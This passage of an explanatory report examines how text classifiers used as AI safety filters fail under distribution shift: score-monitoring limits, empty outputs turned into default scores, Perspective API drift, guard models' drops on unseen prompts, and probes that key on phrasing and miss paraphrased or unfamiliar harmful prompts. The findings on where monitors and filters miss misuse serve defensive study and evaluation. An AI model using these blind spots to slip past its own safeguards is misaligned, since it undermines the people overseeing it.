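| Usherwood and Smit, sentiment of reviews | 300 | Naive Bayes | 49% accuracy | 37% on tweets |
| Usherwood and Smit, sentiment of reviews | 300 | BERT | 60% accuracy | 52% on tweets |
| Usherwood and Smit, sentiment of reviews | 3,000 | BERT | 63% accuracy | 56% on tweets |
| Eight political science tasks | 500 | Inference model | About the same macro-F1 as older methods with 5,000 labels | Not tested |
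| Miller and colleagues, toxic comments, 1% prevalence | 314 | SVM, active learning | F1 of 0.1 | Not tested |
| Kirk and colleagues, Wikipedia abuse, 5% prevalence | 220 | Small RoBERTa relative, active learning | Macro-F1 of 0.73 | Tested on tweets; a few batches matched 20,000 labels |
| Jin and colleagues, sexist or racist tweets | 0 | Class names and unlabelled texts | Macro-F1 of 0.96 | 0.92 when built on SBIC posts |
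| Jin and colleagues, six target groups | 0 | Class names and unlabelled texts | Macro-F1 of 0.77 | 0.58 when built on Waseem and Hovy tweets |
| Girón and colleagues, hate speech | 0 | Prompted Mistral 24B | No training corpus | AUC of 0.79 on four datasets |
| Faulkner and colleagues, harmful requests and other texts | 10 | Granite Guardian corrected by GPT-5.4 | Not tested | About 84% accuracy |

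## How do classifiers fail silently, and can monitoring catch it?

A classifier fails silently when it loses accuracy without producing an error message, an alarm or a drop in its confidence. Ordinary software often stops or prints a warning when it receives the wrong kind of input, but a text classifier returns a label for any text. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) notes that a fall in accuracy from 95% to 80% produces no error signal until correct labels arrive, which can take days or weeks. Monitoring the classifier's scores can reveal some failures sooner, but it misses others and raises false alarms.

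### Fewer matches and confident errors

When a dictionary starts to miss abuse, the corpus looks less harmful. Suppose a forum has 100,000 comments a month, 2,000 of them harmful, and a dictionary matches 60% of the harmful comments and 1% of the harmless ones. It flags 1,200 + 980 = 2,180 comments. A year later, users have switched to insults not on the list, so the dictionary matches only 30% of harmful comments, and the number of harmful comments has risen to 2,500. It now flags 750 + 975 = 1,725. The number of flagged comments has fallen by 21%, although the number of harmful comments has risen by 25%.

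A dictionary classifier gives a comment full of unlisted insults a score of zero, the same score it gives a harmless comment, so the error isn't visible in the output. Someone who ran an English word list on Turkish comments would find almost no abuse, however much the comments contained.

A supervised classifier gives a confidence with each label, but that confidence depends on how far the text is from the boundary between the classes, not on how similar it is to the training texts. In the football example, the model gave an insult missing from its training data an 88% probability of being harmless. Familiar words in a new setting can produce even higher confidence. If the features are word counts, a harmless match report that mentions football three times has a sum of −2 + 3 × 2.5 = 5.5, which the model converts to a 99.6% probability of harm.

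Large guard models make confident errors too. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) measured how often guard models are wrong with more than 90% confidence on benchmarks held out from training. Qwen3Guard was among the strongest classifiers in the comparison, but it made substantially more of these errors than LLaDA-Guard, the paper's own model.

Confident errors do extra damage when a platform uses confidence to decide which texts get a second look. If moderators review only comments with scores between 0.3 and 0.7, they will see neither the unknown insult nor the match report. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) warns that poor calibration silently undermines this kind of selection. It also claims that calibration declines faster than accuracy under a shift, but supports this with a worked example, not a measurement. *Measuring the Wrong Thing* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) found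 that a harmfulness score can still rank prompts fairly well after a shift even though its calibration and old threshold no longer work.

### A classifier that guesses with 73% confidence

*I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports a much more extreme silent failure in a common design, where a language model turns each text into an embedding and a small classifier labels the embedding. If a company updates the language model but keeps the old classifier, the classifier's weights may no longer fit the new embeddings.

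The team took 10,000 comments from Civil Comments, half of them toxic, and computed embeddings with two Qwen language models. They scaled each embedding to a length of 1 and trained a logistic regression on 70% of the comments. To imitate an update, they added random noise to the test embeddings without retraining the classifier.

AUC fell from about 85% to 50%, which is no better than guessing, and accuracy fell to 51.7%. Mean confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and 72% of the errors had a confidence above 0.8. (The paper also reports that 38.4% of all test comments were confident errors. At an accuracy of 51.7%, that would be about 80% of the errors, so the two figures may come from different noise levels.)

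Confidence stays high because noise changes the sign of the classifier's sum without reducing its magnitude. Suppose a toxic comment has a sum of 2, which gives an 88% probability of harm. If the noise adds −4, the sum becomes −2, and the classifier is now 88% confident that the comment is harmless.

The noise was probably far larger than the paper suggests. Sahoo and colleagues describe a noise level of 0.02 as 2% of the embedding's length, or a turn of about 1 degree. But their formula adds a separate random number with a standard deviation of 0.02 to every coordinate, and the smaller model's embeddings have 896 coordinates. The total length of the noise is then about

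0.02 × √896 ≈ 0.60

The noise is about 60% as large as a typical coordinate of the embedding, which is about 0.033. In 896 dimensions, random noise is almost at right angles to the embedding, so it turns the embedding by arctan(0.60), or about 31 degrees. The paper's explanation of the collapse also adds up the noise over all 896 dimensions, which makes sense only if the noise is per coordinate.

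Sahoo and colleagues found that AUC fell little at noise levels below 0.01 but collapsed above 0.02, and they conclude that tiny changes can break a classifier. If the noise is per coordinate, however, these levels correspond to turns of about 17 and 31 degrees, so the classifier withstood a fairly large change before it failed.

They also tried adding the same small vector to every embedding. At a level of 0.02, this really would turn each embedding by about 1 degree. It would also add nearly the same amount to every comment's sum, which could ruin the threshold but should hardly affect the ranking. Yet AUC fell to around 50% at the highest level here too. The published formula does not easily explain that, so the code may have done something different.

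None of these tests used a real model update. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that their noise may not resemble one, and they list the size of real changes as an open question. Light fine-tuning might barely move the embeddings, while switching to a different model could make the classifier's old weights meaningless.

Their claim that instruction tuning makes toxic text harder to detect is also weak. Confident errors were more common with the instruction-tuned model than with the base model (42.1% compared with 35.2%), but the tuned model has 4 billion parameters and the base model has 0.6 billion, so the difference could come from size.

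The experiment shows that a classifier's accuracy can drop to chance while its mean confidence stays fairly high. It is less convincing as evidence that monitoring would miss the failure, because the fall in mean confidence from 0.85 to 0.73 is large. If individual confidences have a standard deviation of 0.15, the mean of 100 of them has a standard error of 0.015, one-eighth of the fall. Someone tracking the scores would have seen a change, but not that accuracy had dropped to chance.

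### How score monitoring works

Score monitoring compares a classifier's recent scores with its earlier ones. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) tested this against other ways of detecting a shift without labels, such as comparing the raw inputs or training a second classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. Comparing the classifier's output probabilities worked best overall, and it takes little extra computation because the classifier already produces them.

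Rabanser and colleagues compared fixed batches of data. Leong applies the same idea to a continuous stream of prompts:

1. **Reference window.** Collect a set of scores from a period when the classifier was known to work, and keep them fixed.
2. **Sliding window.** Keep the latest 100 scores, dropping the oldest whenever a new one arrives.
3. **Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) statistic.** For every possible score, calculate the share of each window at or below it. The KS statistic is the largest difference between the two shares.
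4. **Threshold.** Run the monitor on streams without a shift and record the highest statistic in each. Leong used 50 such streams and set the threshold at the 97th percentile of the 50 maxima. The monitor raises an alarm when the statistic exceeds it.

In symbols, D = max |F_window(s) − F_reference(s)| over all scores s, where F(s) is the share of scores at or below s. The table gives an invented example.

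| Score | Reference scores at or below it | Latest 100 scores at or below it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 80% | 47% | 0.33 |
| 0.2 | 90% | 55% | 0.35 |
| 0.5 | 96% | 96% | 0 |
| 0.9 | 99% | 99% | 0 |

If the difference is no larger at any other score, the KS statistic is 0.35. For a single comparison of two windows of 100 scores, the usual 5% significance threshold is about 0.19. A monitor repeats the comparison after every text, so it has many chances to exceed that threshold by luck. The example also exceeds 0.29, one of Leong's calibrated thresholds.

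How often this method detects a shift depends on the size of the shift and the number of new scores. Rabanser and colleagues simulated many shifts on two standard image datasets, for instance by rotating images, adding noise or removing images of one class. The table shows the share of these shifts that the method detected.

| New images | All shifts | Small shifts | Large shifts | Fewer images of one class |
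|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 47% | 14% | 82% | 7% |
| 1,000 | 70% | 40% | 96% | 40% |
| 10,000 | 79% | 54% | 100% | 70% |

Removing images of one class, which is a prevalence shift, was among the hardest changes to detect. These rates may not carry over to text. The datasets also had ten classes of similar size, whereas harmful texts are usually a small minority.

### Missed failures and false alarms

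A score monitor cannot detect a pure concept shift, in which the correct labels change but the texts do not. Suppose a platform receives 10,000 comments a week, 100 of them hateful, and its classifier finds 80 of the 100. The platform then extends its hate speech policy to political groups. Another 200 of the weekly comments, such as "Greens are vermin", now count as hateful, and the classifier gives all of them low scores. Recall falls from 80% to 27% (80 of 300). The comments and their scores are the same as before, so the KS statistic does not change.

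Rare harm causes a similar problem even when the texts do change. If 1% of comments are harmful and the people writing them find a wording that the classifier misses completely, at most 1% of the scores change, so the underlying difference between the two windows is at most 0.01. A window of 100 comments would contain about one harmful comment, and even in a single comparison, each window would need about 37,000 scores for a difference of 0.01 to be significant.

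The monitor can also raise an alarm when the classifier works as well as before. The scores in the invented example could come from a news site that has just opened a gaming forum, where people swear a lot without attacking anyone. Most forum comments score between 0.2 and 0.5, higher than comments on news articles but below the cut-off. If half of the latest comments come from the forum, the KS statistic reaches 0.35, even though the share of flagged comments is still 4% and every label may be right.

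Rabanser and colleagues found examples of harmless shifts. In one, they trained a classifier on photographs of objects taken from one side and tested it on photographs taken from the other. The shift detector detected the difference, but the classifier's accuracy did not fall. They even detected a shift between the official training and test sets of MNIST, a widely used collection of handwritten digits, because people had drawn the sixes slightly differently.

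### A test on safety classifiers

Leong's preprint tests the monitor on four classifiers that screen prompts for language models. Two are small fine-tuned models with 86 million parameters, and the others are the guard models Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma. Each test stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 of a new kind, such as paraphrased harmful requests, text in Singlish (a creole spoken in Singapore) or jailbreaks (prompts meant to get round a model's safety training). Each classifier was run with every combination of five kinds of shift, two window sizes and 20 random orderings, for a total of 800 runs.

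In 86.8% of the runs, the monitor raised its first alarm after the new prompts began and raised none on a matching stream without them. It raised an alarm at some point in every run, so the other 13.2% all had false alarms, either before the change or on the matching stream. With a window of 100 scores, the mean delay was 39.7 inputs. The delay varied by classifier and type of shift, from about 24 inputs for one of the small models on jailbreaks to about 94 for Llama Guard on Singlish.

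These figures do not show that the monitor can detect a loss of accuracy. The reference prompts were harmless and the new ones mostly harmful, so the test measures a constructed change in scores, as Leong points out. A perfect classifier would have triggered the alarm quickly, because its scores would have jumped from 0 to 1 when the harmful prompts arrived. A classifier that missed every harmful prompt, giving them the same low scores as the harmless ones, would not have triggered it.

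One of the five shifts illustrates this by accident. It was meant to hide harmful requests inside long harmless texts, but the software cut every text to its first 1,000 characters, so the classifiers processed only harmless material in 200 of the 300 texts. The monitor still passed the test in 78% to 95% of these runs, and Leong interprets the alarms as a response to the harmless wrapping.

As the gaming example suggests, a change in the mix of users can raise the false alarm rate. Leong assembled 3,768 harmless prompts from five sources, including programming questions, creative writing and longer conversations, and ran one of the small classifiers on them. With the threshold set on the original, more uniform prompts, the false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. After Leong reset the threshold on the mixed prompts, the rate fell to 2.6%.

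Creative writing was the main cause. The classifier scored 62% of the harmless creative prompts above 0.5, and Leong removed those prompts before the test, so false alarms could be even more common in real traffic. Resetting the threshold helps only until the mix of prompts changes again.

All the false alarm rates are rough estimates. Each threshold depends on the highest values from only 50 streams, and some prompts in those streams also appeared in the streams used to measure false alarms. The current version of the preprint lists nineteen corrections to the previous one, though the main detection result barely changed.

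### Empty answers that become scores

Prompted classifiers can fail by returning no judgement. Leong asked three reasoning models, o3, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to rate the risk of 100 prompts from 0 to 1. Such models generate hidden reasoning before they answer, and that reasoning counts towards their output limit. With a limit of 16 tokens (words or parts of words), the models used all 16 on reasoning and returned an empty answer every time. With a limit of 500 tokens, they returned a valid score for at least 99% of the prompts and perfectly separated the harmful prompts from the harmless ones.

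The damage occurs when the program that reads the answers finds no number and fills in a default score. Leong's program used 1, the highest risk, which made several models in an early screening appear to rate even harmless prompts as extremely dangerous. Leong at first suspected a side effect of how the models had been trained. The false alarms from a default of 1 are easy to notice, whereas a default of 0 would let through every harmful prompt that didn't receive a score.

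A token limit that is only slightly too low is harder to notice. With simple, harmless prompts, half of o3's answers were valid at 46 tokens, but harmful prompts with an attack string attached needed 117 tokens to reach the same rate. At 80 tokens, Leong's fitted curve gives valid answers for more than 99% of the harmless prompts, but o3 returned valid answers for only 13% of the harmful ones. A developer who tested the system on a few everyday prompts would see nothing wrong. The harmful prompts were also longer, so the experiment does not show whether harmfulness itself made o3 reason for longer.

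Score monitoring would not catch a limit that was too low from the start. When every answer is empty, the reference and sliding windows contain the same default score, so the KS statistic stays at zero.

### Labelled audits and fixed test sets

The most dependable check is a regular audit in which people label a sample of recent texts according to the current policy, because labels based on the old policy would hide the kind of concept shift that a score monitor misses. Precision needs few enough labels to check every month. If each audit uses the 246 flagged texts needed for a 5-point margin of error, the difference between two audits has a margin of about 7 points, so a fall from 80% to 70% would be detectable, but a fall to 75% might not be.

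Measuring recall takes far more labels when harmful text is rare, so a team may be able to run a full recall audit only a few times a year. Faulkner and colleagues found that accuracy estimates made without labels can be badly off on a new corpus, so these estimates can't replace an audit.

An alarm from a score monitor is a good reason to bring an audit forward. Rabanser and colleagues suggest a quick test for whether a shift is harmful. A second classifier is trained to distinguish reference inputs from new ones, and people label the new inputs it scores as most distinctive. If the original classifier is accurate on these, the shift is probably harmless. In their image experiments, this required labels for only 0.1% to 1% of the new inputs. In the gaming example, the most distinctive comments would be harmless swearing, and moderators could quickly see whether the classifier had passed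 them. But the method concentrates on unusual texts, so it can't replace a random sample, and it can't detect a change in policy alone.

Repairing a system after an audit can greatly reduce the number of requests it answers. In *Available Guardrails*, the correct outcomes for some requests changed while the requests stayed the same. At a severity of 5%, recalibrating with fresh labels restored the system's precision to 0.91, but it then answered only about half as many requests. At 10%, the recalibrated system answered none. Monitoring was also slow to detect small changes of this kind. At a severity of 2.5%, the detection rate within 2,000 probes was 11.3%.

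Because the texts and labels in a fixed test set stay the same, any difference in the results must come from a change to the system, such as a new language model, prompt, word list or threshold. Sahoo and colleagues recommend retraining the classifier and checking it on labelled texts whenever the underlying language model changes. Whether or not their noise was the right size, this check would catch a drop to 50% AUC before the update reached users.

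Testing a classifier on the same texts before and after an update also makes small losses easier to detect. Suppose it labels 900 of 1,000 texts correctly before the update and 880 afterwards. If the two scores came from separate samples of 1,000, the 2-point difference would be within the margin of error. With the same texts, the team can count the labels that changed. If 25 went from right to wrong and 5 from wrong to right, chance alone would produce such an uneven split less than once in 1,000 updates. Because the texts never change, the test can't detect failures on new slang. The team also has to relabel the texts whenever the policy changes.

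Both audits and fixed tests should count invalid outputs as failures. Suppose a team tests o3 on 100 harmful prompts with the 80-token limit and gets 13 valid scores, all high, and 87 empty answers. Recall is 100% if the team leaves out the empty answers, but 13% if it counts them as failures. The live system should also record empty answers as errors instead of scores, and either retry with a higher limit or send the prompt to a person.

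## What does this mean for safety filters and misuse detectors?

The filters around language models are also dictionaries and supervised classifiers, and they lose accuracy on unfamiliar texts for the same reasons. Independent tests have found large drops in accuracy in toxicity scorers, guard models and classifiers that use a language model's internal state. These drops are especially serious in misuse detection, where harmful requests are so rare that a false positive rate of 1% can produce far more false flags than correct ones.

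### Where the filters are used

Developers can filter a model's training data, screen prompts and responses while the model is in use, and score a finished model's responses by how harmful they are.

The simplest filter is a blocklist, a dictionary used to block or remove any text containing a listed term. Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, say that blocklists protect against exact matches but fail to generalise to other toxic content. Blocklists are also more likely to wrongly remove longer training documents. If matches occur at random in harmless text, averaging one per 2,000 words, a blocklist would remove about 63% of harmless 2,000-word documents.

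A toxicity scorer is a supervised classifier that gives each text a score between 0 and 1. The best known is the Perspective API, which Google's subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, found 241 papers that use or study it. Researchers used it to filter training data in 29 of them and to evaluate language models in 61. Google and DeepMind have reported using it to remove toxic text from training data.

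Guard models are usually language models further trained to label prompts and responses. *UniGuard* (2026) describes Qwen3Guard and Llama Guard 3 as widely used, and also tests newer guard models that check AI agents' actions or apply a custom policy.

A probe is a small classifier, often a logistic regression, that monitors a language model. Its input is the model's activations, the numbers the model computes while it processes a prompt. Because the model computes these anyway, a probe takes very little extra compute to run. Google DeepMind uses probes to detect misuse of its Gemini models, as Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*.

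### Perspective on American news

Jigsaw trained Perspective on online comments, but political scientists have also used it to measure incivility elsewhere. *From Toxicity in Online Comments to Incivility in American News* (Hede, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 51 transcripts from February 2019, taken from one television programme each on PBS, MSNBC and Fox News. Two people rated each of 219 excerpts of about 200 words on four ten-point scales, such as polite to rude.

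The raters found Fox the least civil and PBS the most civil. Perspective also rated Fox the least civil, but rated PBS significantly less civil than MSNBC. Its scores correlated at 0.51 with the raters' scores for excerpts and at 0.29 with the number of uncivil remarks per transcript.

Averaging did not help here because it can cancel out random errors, but Perspective's errors differed by channel. Much of MSNBC's incivility was sarcastic. One excerpt mocking the White House had an incivility rating of 7.5 out of 10 but a Perspective score of 0.12. Words such as "Black", "gay" and "Muslim" also raised scores. Jigsaw had already modified Perspective to reduce this effect and checked it with simple sentences that name an identity, but Hede and colleagues still found the effect with other sentence templates.

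Perspective was better at avoiding false alarms on single excerpts. Only one excerpt that the raters considered civil or borderline scored above 0.5. Perspective would have been more useful for finding open insults than for comparing channels.

The length of the excerpts may also have lowered Perspective's accuracy. Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit missing from its published documentation. That is about 90 words, so if the limit already applied in this test, Perspective left more than half of each excerpt unscored.

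### Perspective and 17,280 readers

Social media comments are much closer to Perspective's training data, but its high scores were unreliable on them too. Kumar and colleagues asked 17,280 people in the United States to rate 107,620 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. Five people rated each comment, and the team counted it as toxic if the median rating was at least "moderately toxic". Of the comments that Perspective scored between 0.8 and 0.9, 37% were toxic, as were about half of those it scored 0.9 or more. The raters agreed with Perspective on 98% of the comments it scored below 0.1.

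The team then read 200 comments where Perspective's scores differed most from the raters'. Of the 100 that Perspective scored too high, 82 contained profanity that the raters did not consider toxic, such as a compliment with a swear word in it. Of the 100 that it scored too low, 39 attacked minorities, women or LGBTQ+ people. Perspective is a trained model, but one would expect a list of swear words to make the same kinds of errors.

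No single classifier could have satisfied all the participants, because they disagreed at least partly on 85% of the comments. People who identified as LGBTQ+, for example, had 1.64 times the odds of rating a comment as toxic, other things being equal. The correct label therefore depends partly on the reader, which amounts to concept shift between groups of users.

Kumar and colleagues report that giving each participant a personal threshold raised accuracy from 37% to 68%. This overstates the benefit because the shared threshold was a weak baseline. It flagged most comments, and judging by their figures, a program that flagged nothing would have been right about 60% of the time.

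They also tested an Instagram classifier that warns users who are about to post abuse. It flagged 41 of 150 highly toxic comments and none of 50 harmless ones. Unlike Perspective, it made few false alarms and missed most of the abuse.

### What has changed in Perspective

These results come from versions of Perspective that no longer exist. Jigsaw has since retrained the model without version numbers or a public list of changes. Hartmann and colleagues cite a test by Pozzobon and colleagues, who rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a benchmark for language models, with a later version. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and only 232 changed the other way, so the number labelled toxic fell by 49%. Rescoring also changed the ranking of 37 language models on another benchmark.

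The comparison had no human labels, so the later scores may be better or worse than the earlier ones. It does show that two studies from different years can't be compared by their Perspective scores alone. Perspective also remained weak outside its original domain. In a 2025 test on tweets by members of the US Congress, its F1 for incivility never exceeded 0.33 at any threshold.

According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Perspective will close on 31 December 2026, and Jigsaw will not help users migrate to another tool. Nobody will then be able to check old results by running Perspective again. To preserve a record, Hartmann and colleagues have released its scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets.

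Replacing Perspective with another classifier may not remove its errors. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on datasets published by Jigsaw, Perspective's developer, so it probably has some of the same weaknesses.

### Guard models on unseen prompts

A guard model's score on public benchmarks can greatly overstate its accuracy on new prompts. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports that Qwen3Guard-8B classified 85.3% of all test prompts correctly but only 33.8% of those that did not come from public datasets. The reported gap of 57.2 points between public and new prompts implies an accuracy of about 91% on the public ones. The new prompts would then make up only about a tenth of the test, too few to lower the overall score much. The guard model may have been trained on some of the public prompts,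 or the new ones may be harder.

False alarm rates vary just as widely. *Poly-Guard* (2025) includes queries related to the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. The first Llama Guard wrongly flagged 0.3% of the harmless ones, Llama Guard 2 flagged 5.6%, and a small version of Llama Guard 3 flagged 48%. A company that replaced Llama Guard 2 with the small Llama Guard 3 could have gone from blocking few harmless queries like these to blocking almost half. Amazon's Bedrock filter flagged 7% and Microsoft's Azure filter 0.1%. A low rate doesn't prove that a filter is good, because a filter that flags nothing has a rate of zero.

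More training data may help. *TRACE* (2026) compares 18 guard models on prompts, reasoning traces (the intermediate text a model generates before its answer) and final answers. YuFeng-XGuard-8B beat Qwen3Guard-8B on reasoning traces and final answers, even though they have the same base model. *TRACE* suggests that YuFeng-XGuard's larger training set explains the difference, but a comparison of two models is weak evidence.

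Some results are more favourable. AlDahoul, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Guardians of digital safety*, report few false positives and false negatives for filters based on language models on tweets, product reviews and news articles. Muminovic (2025), in *Moderating Harm*, gave three general models a short prompt and 5,080 YouTube comments, 26% of them harmful. GPT-4.1 flagged 84% of the harmful comments and 3.8% of the harmless ones. Claude 3 Opus flagged 72% and 2.2%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro flagged 87.5% and 9.5%. These are old models, but they needed no training on YouTube comments.

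### The PAN 2026 safety task

The most direct recent evidence comes from PAN, a series of public competitions in text analysis. In one 2026 task, teams received a query and a language model's reasoning trace and had to decide whether the trace was safe. The training traces were all in one language and were usually 8,000 to 12,000 characters long. The test traces averaged 424 characters and covered more than 15 languages.

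*Writerslogic at PAN 2026* (Condrey, 2026) reports macro-F1 for several systems on validation texts similar to the training data and on the test set.

| System | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|
| XLM-RoBERTa (a multilingual relative of BERT) | 0.834 | 0.448 |
| Logistic regression on weighted word counts | 0.793 | 0.500 |
| Refusal patterns alone | 0.624 | 0.350 |
| Decision trees on 28 hand-made features | 0.502 | 0.362 |
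| Five language models combined | – | 0.551 |
| Two simpler questions | – | 0.640 |
| Two questions combined with other language-model judgements | – | 0.660 |

If the two classes were equally common, random guessing would score about 0.5, so XLM-RoBERTa had learned almost nothing that carried over. Logistic regression, a much simpler model, did slightly better.

Condrey's table shows two systems with lower test scores than the system with the highest validation score, although he writes that this system scored lowest on the test. Among the four systems with both scores, those with higher validation scores generally had higher test scores. Validation was therefore somewhat useful for ranking the systems, but it was no help in predicting how well they would do.

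The system that scored 0.640 used two checks to decide whether a trace was safe. Claude Sonnet first classified the query as harmful or not. The system then searched the trace for a refusal, such as an apology or a reference to policy, using a dictionary of more than 100 patterns in 22 languages. It labeled the trace unsafe if the query was harmful and no refusal pattern matched.

Both questions are easier to answer on a new corpus than the original question. A refusal in a short Spanish trace looks much like a refusal in a long one, even if the topics have nothing in common. But refusal patterns alone scored only 0.350, so the dictionary worked only when combined with a judgement about the query. The rule also ignores the rest of the trace, which may contain the harm.

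The new system also used a much larger language model than XLM-RoBERTa, so its improvement can't all be credited to the split. The five combined language models are a fairer comparison, and the two-question system beat them by 0.09. The best team in the task scored 0.75, which still leaves many errors.

### Why probes generalise poorly

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) found that probes also often rely on superficial patterns, even though the activations they use come from a language model that has learned from enormous amounts of text. They trained probes for seven language models to separate one dataset of harmful prompts from one of harmless prompts. The probes were more than 98% accurate on other prompts from the same two datasets, but detected between 0% and 43% of the prompts in two unseen datasets of harmful prompts.

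A naive Bayes classifier that used only counts of words and short word sequences did nearly as well on the familiar data, usually with accuracy above 95%. A classifier could therefore do well on that data without any understanding of what makes text harmful.

To find out what the probes had learned, Wang and colleagues made harmless copies of harmful prompts. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". They then paraphrased the copies so that their phrasing no longer resembled that of the harmful prompts. The table shows the percentage of prompts that the probes classified correctly for one dataset, AdvBench.

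| Monitored language model | Harmful originals | Harmless copies | Paraphrased harmless copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 99.0 | 24.4 | 82.7 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 99.5 | 20.6 | 96.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 (14B) | 99.5 | 26.4 | 99.8 |

The probes flagged most of the harmless copies and far fewer of the paraphrases, so they had largely learned how harmful prompts were phrased. They also responded to single words, as a blocklist does. They raised false alarms on 40% to 80% of harmless prompts with dangerous-looking vocabulary, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process.

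The training data partly explain the poor result. With one harmful and one harmless dataset, any difference between the two predicts the label, including differences in style unrelated to harm. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained probes on many datasets at once and tested them on one held-out dataset at a time. A probe for Llama 3.1 had an AUC of 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation and 0.912 on the held-out datasets, which means the chance that a random harmful prompt scores below a random harmless one rose from 0.4% to 8.8%.

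These figures are much better than those of Wang and colleagues, probably in part because the training data was more varied. It is also easier to score well on AUC, since it does not depend on the old threshold. But the more varied data did not remove the shortcuts. Six of the 17 datasets in Fomin's held-out tests contain only malicious prompts and five contain only harmless ones, so a probe can still improve its score by recognising which dataset a prompt came from. A separate classifier identified a prompt's dataset from its activations with 96.6% accuracy. Standard remedies, such as reweighting the training prompts, did not close the gap.

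A small change to the input helps somewhat. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026), who work at the security company Zenity, add an instruction after the user's prompt that asks the language model to label the prompt as malicious or benign. They apply the probe at the end of this instruction, then remove the instruction so that it doesn't affect the answer the user receives. This raised AUC on unseen datasets by up to about 4 points, though the gain was small for one of the three language models, whose probe was already accurate. Asking for a label of "A" or "B", without explaining either, worked about as well.

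Length causes a different kind of shift. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones, and training on long prompts would have cost more than ten times as much. A probe that averages its scores over a whole prompt dilutes the effect of a short harmful passage in a long text. Another common design, which gives some words more weight than others, raised too many false alarms on long texts. The team's new designs, which use the highest score at any position or in any short stretch of text, did better on long prompts. However, the team concludes that broad generalisation also requires varied training data.

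### Rare misuse and costly false alarms

Even a filter that transfers well is hard to use when nearly all prompts are harmless. Suppose a service receives 10 million prompts a day, of which 1,000 are attempts at serious misuse. David and Fomin cite a 2025 test in which probes found 43% of the harmful inputs in shifted data at a false positive rate of 1%. At those rates, the service would flag 430 misuse attempts and about 100,000 harmless prompts every day. Reviewers would have to read more than 230 flagged prompts, on average, to find one real case.

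For half the flags to be correct, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.0043%. A team would have to check about 70,000 harmless prompts without a false alarm to be 95% sure that the true rate is no higher than that. Fomin's whole benchmark has about 56,000 harmless prompts.

Confirmed examples of misuse are scarce, and most come from prompts that a filter has already flagged, so retraining the filter on them gives it few examples of the misuse it misses. In some fields, the prompt alone isn't enough to determine whether a request is harmful. Kramár and colleagues point out that harmful cybersecurity requests closely resemble common and valuable requests from people defending their systems.

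A developer also has to decide how many missed attempts at misuse to accept to avoid one false alarm. Kramár and colleagues chose their thresholds by minimising a weighted sum of the two error rates, with the most weight on false alarms from ordinary traffic. This weighting reduces the number of harmless users who are flagged, but more misuse is missed.

Judging users by several prompts can strengthen the evidence. If false alarms were independent and occurred 1% of the time, a harmless user with 50 prompts would have about a 1 in 7,000 chance of five or more flags. But they are not independent. A security engineer may write 50 similar prompts and have a badly generalising probe flag them all for the same reason.

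### What developers disclose

How much outsiders can learn about a deployed filter depends heavily on its developer. Jigsaw published model descriptions, advice on thresholds and tests of Perspective's biases, which Hartmann and colleagues consider unusually open for a commercial service. They warn that Perspective's faults may be so well documented partly because of this openness, and that these faults don't prove closed competitors are better.

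Jigsaw also disclosed that it had scaled the scores on a dataset in which half the texts were toxic. Because of prevalence shift, a score that meant a 90% chance of toxicity there would mean only about an 8% chance on a corpus where 1% of texts are toxic. But Jigsaw did not document who had labelled the training data or what they had read, so outsiders could measure biases but not trace their cause.

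Retraining is a problem with other services too. Users of OpenAI's moderation service request the model by the name "omni-moderation-latest", and OpenAI can change the model behind that name. Users who don't rerun a fixed test set may never notice the change.

Google DeepMind's paper on the Gemini probes is more informative about domain shift than most because it lists which kinds of text the team used for training, setting thresholds and testing. Long prompts and known jailbreaks appear only in the test data, so the results measure performance on unfamiliar inputs. The harmless texts include real user traffic with personal information removed. But the main measure is a weighted mixture of error rates, which readers can't easily convert into false alarms per day.

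### Do several layers help?

Developers can combine filters so that one catches what another misses. A word list can find known terms predictably and with little computation, a trained model can take context into account, and people can review samples of the results. Earlier evidence supports such combinations, since adding rules to a BERT model that transferred poorly improved its performance on every test set.

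In the Gemini team's two-stage system, a probe passes prompts it scores very low and flags those it scores very high, and a prompted language model decides the rest. Sending about 8% of cases to the language model gave a lower error than either stage alone, at a small fraction of the cost of using the language model for everything, though the error bars are wide.

The main objection is that layers trained on similar data share blind spots. Suppose 70% of harmful texts are explicit and 30% implicit, and that two filters each find 95% of the explicit texts and 10% of the implicit ones. Each filter alone misses 30.5% of harmful texts. If their errors were unrelated, the two together would miss 0.305², or about 9%. But both are weak on implicit texts. Even if their errors are unrelated within each type, together they miss

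0.7 × 0.05² + 0.3 × 0.9² ≈ 24.5%

The second filter therefore removes only about a fifth of the misses, while its false alarms add to those of the first.

Filters from different companies can have the same weakness. In Muminovic's test, GPT-4.1, Gemini and Claude all did poorly on sarcasm, coded insults and slang that mixes languages. In the PAN task, the two-question system's macro-F1 rose by only 0.02 when further judgements from language models were added.

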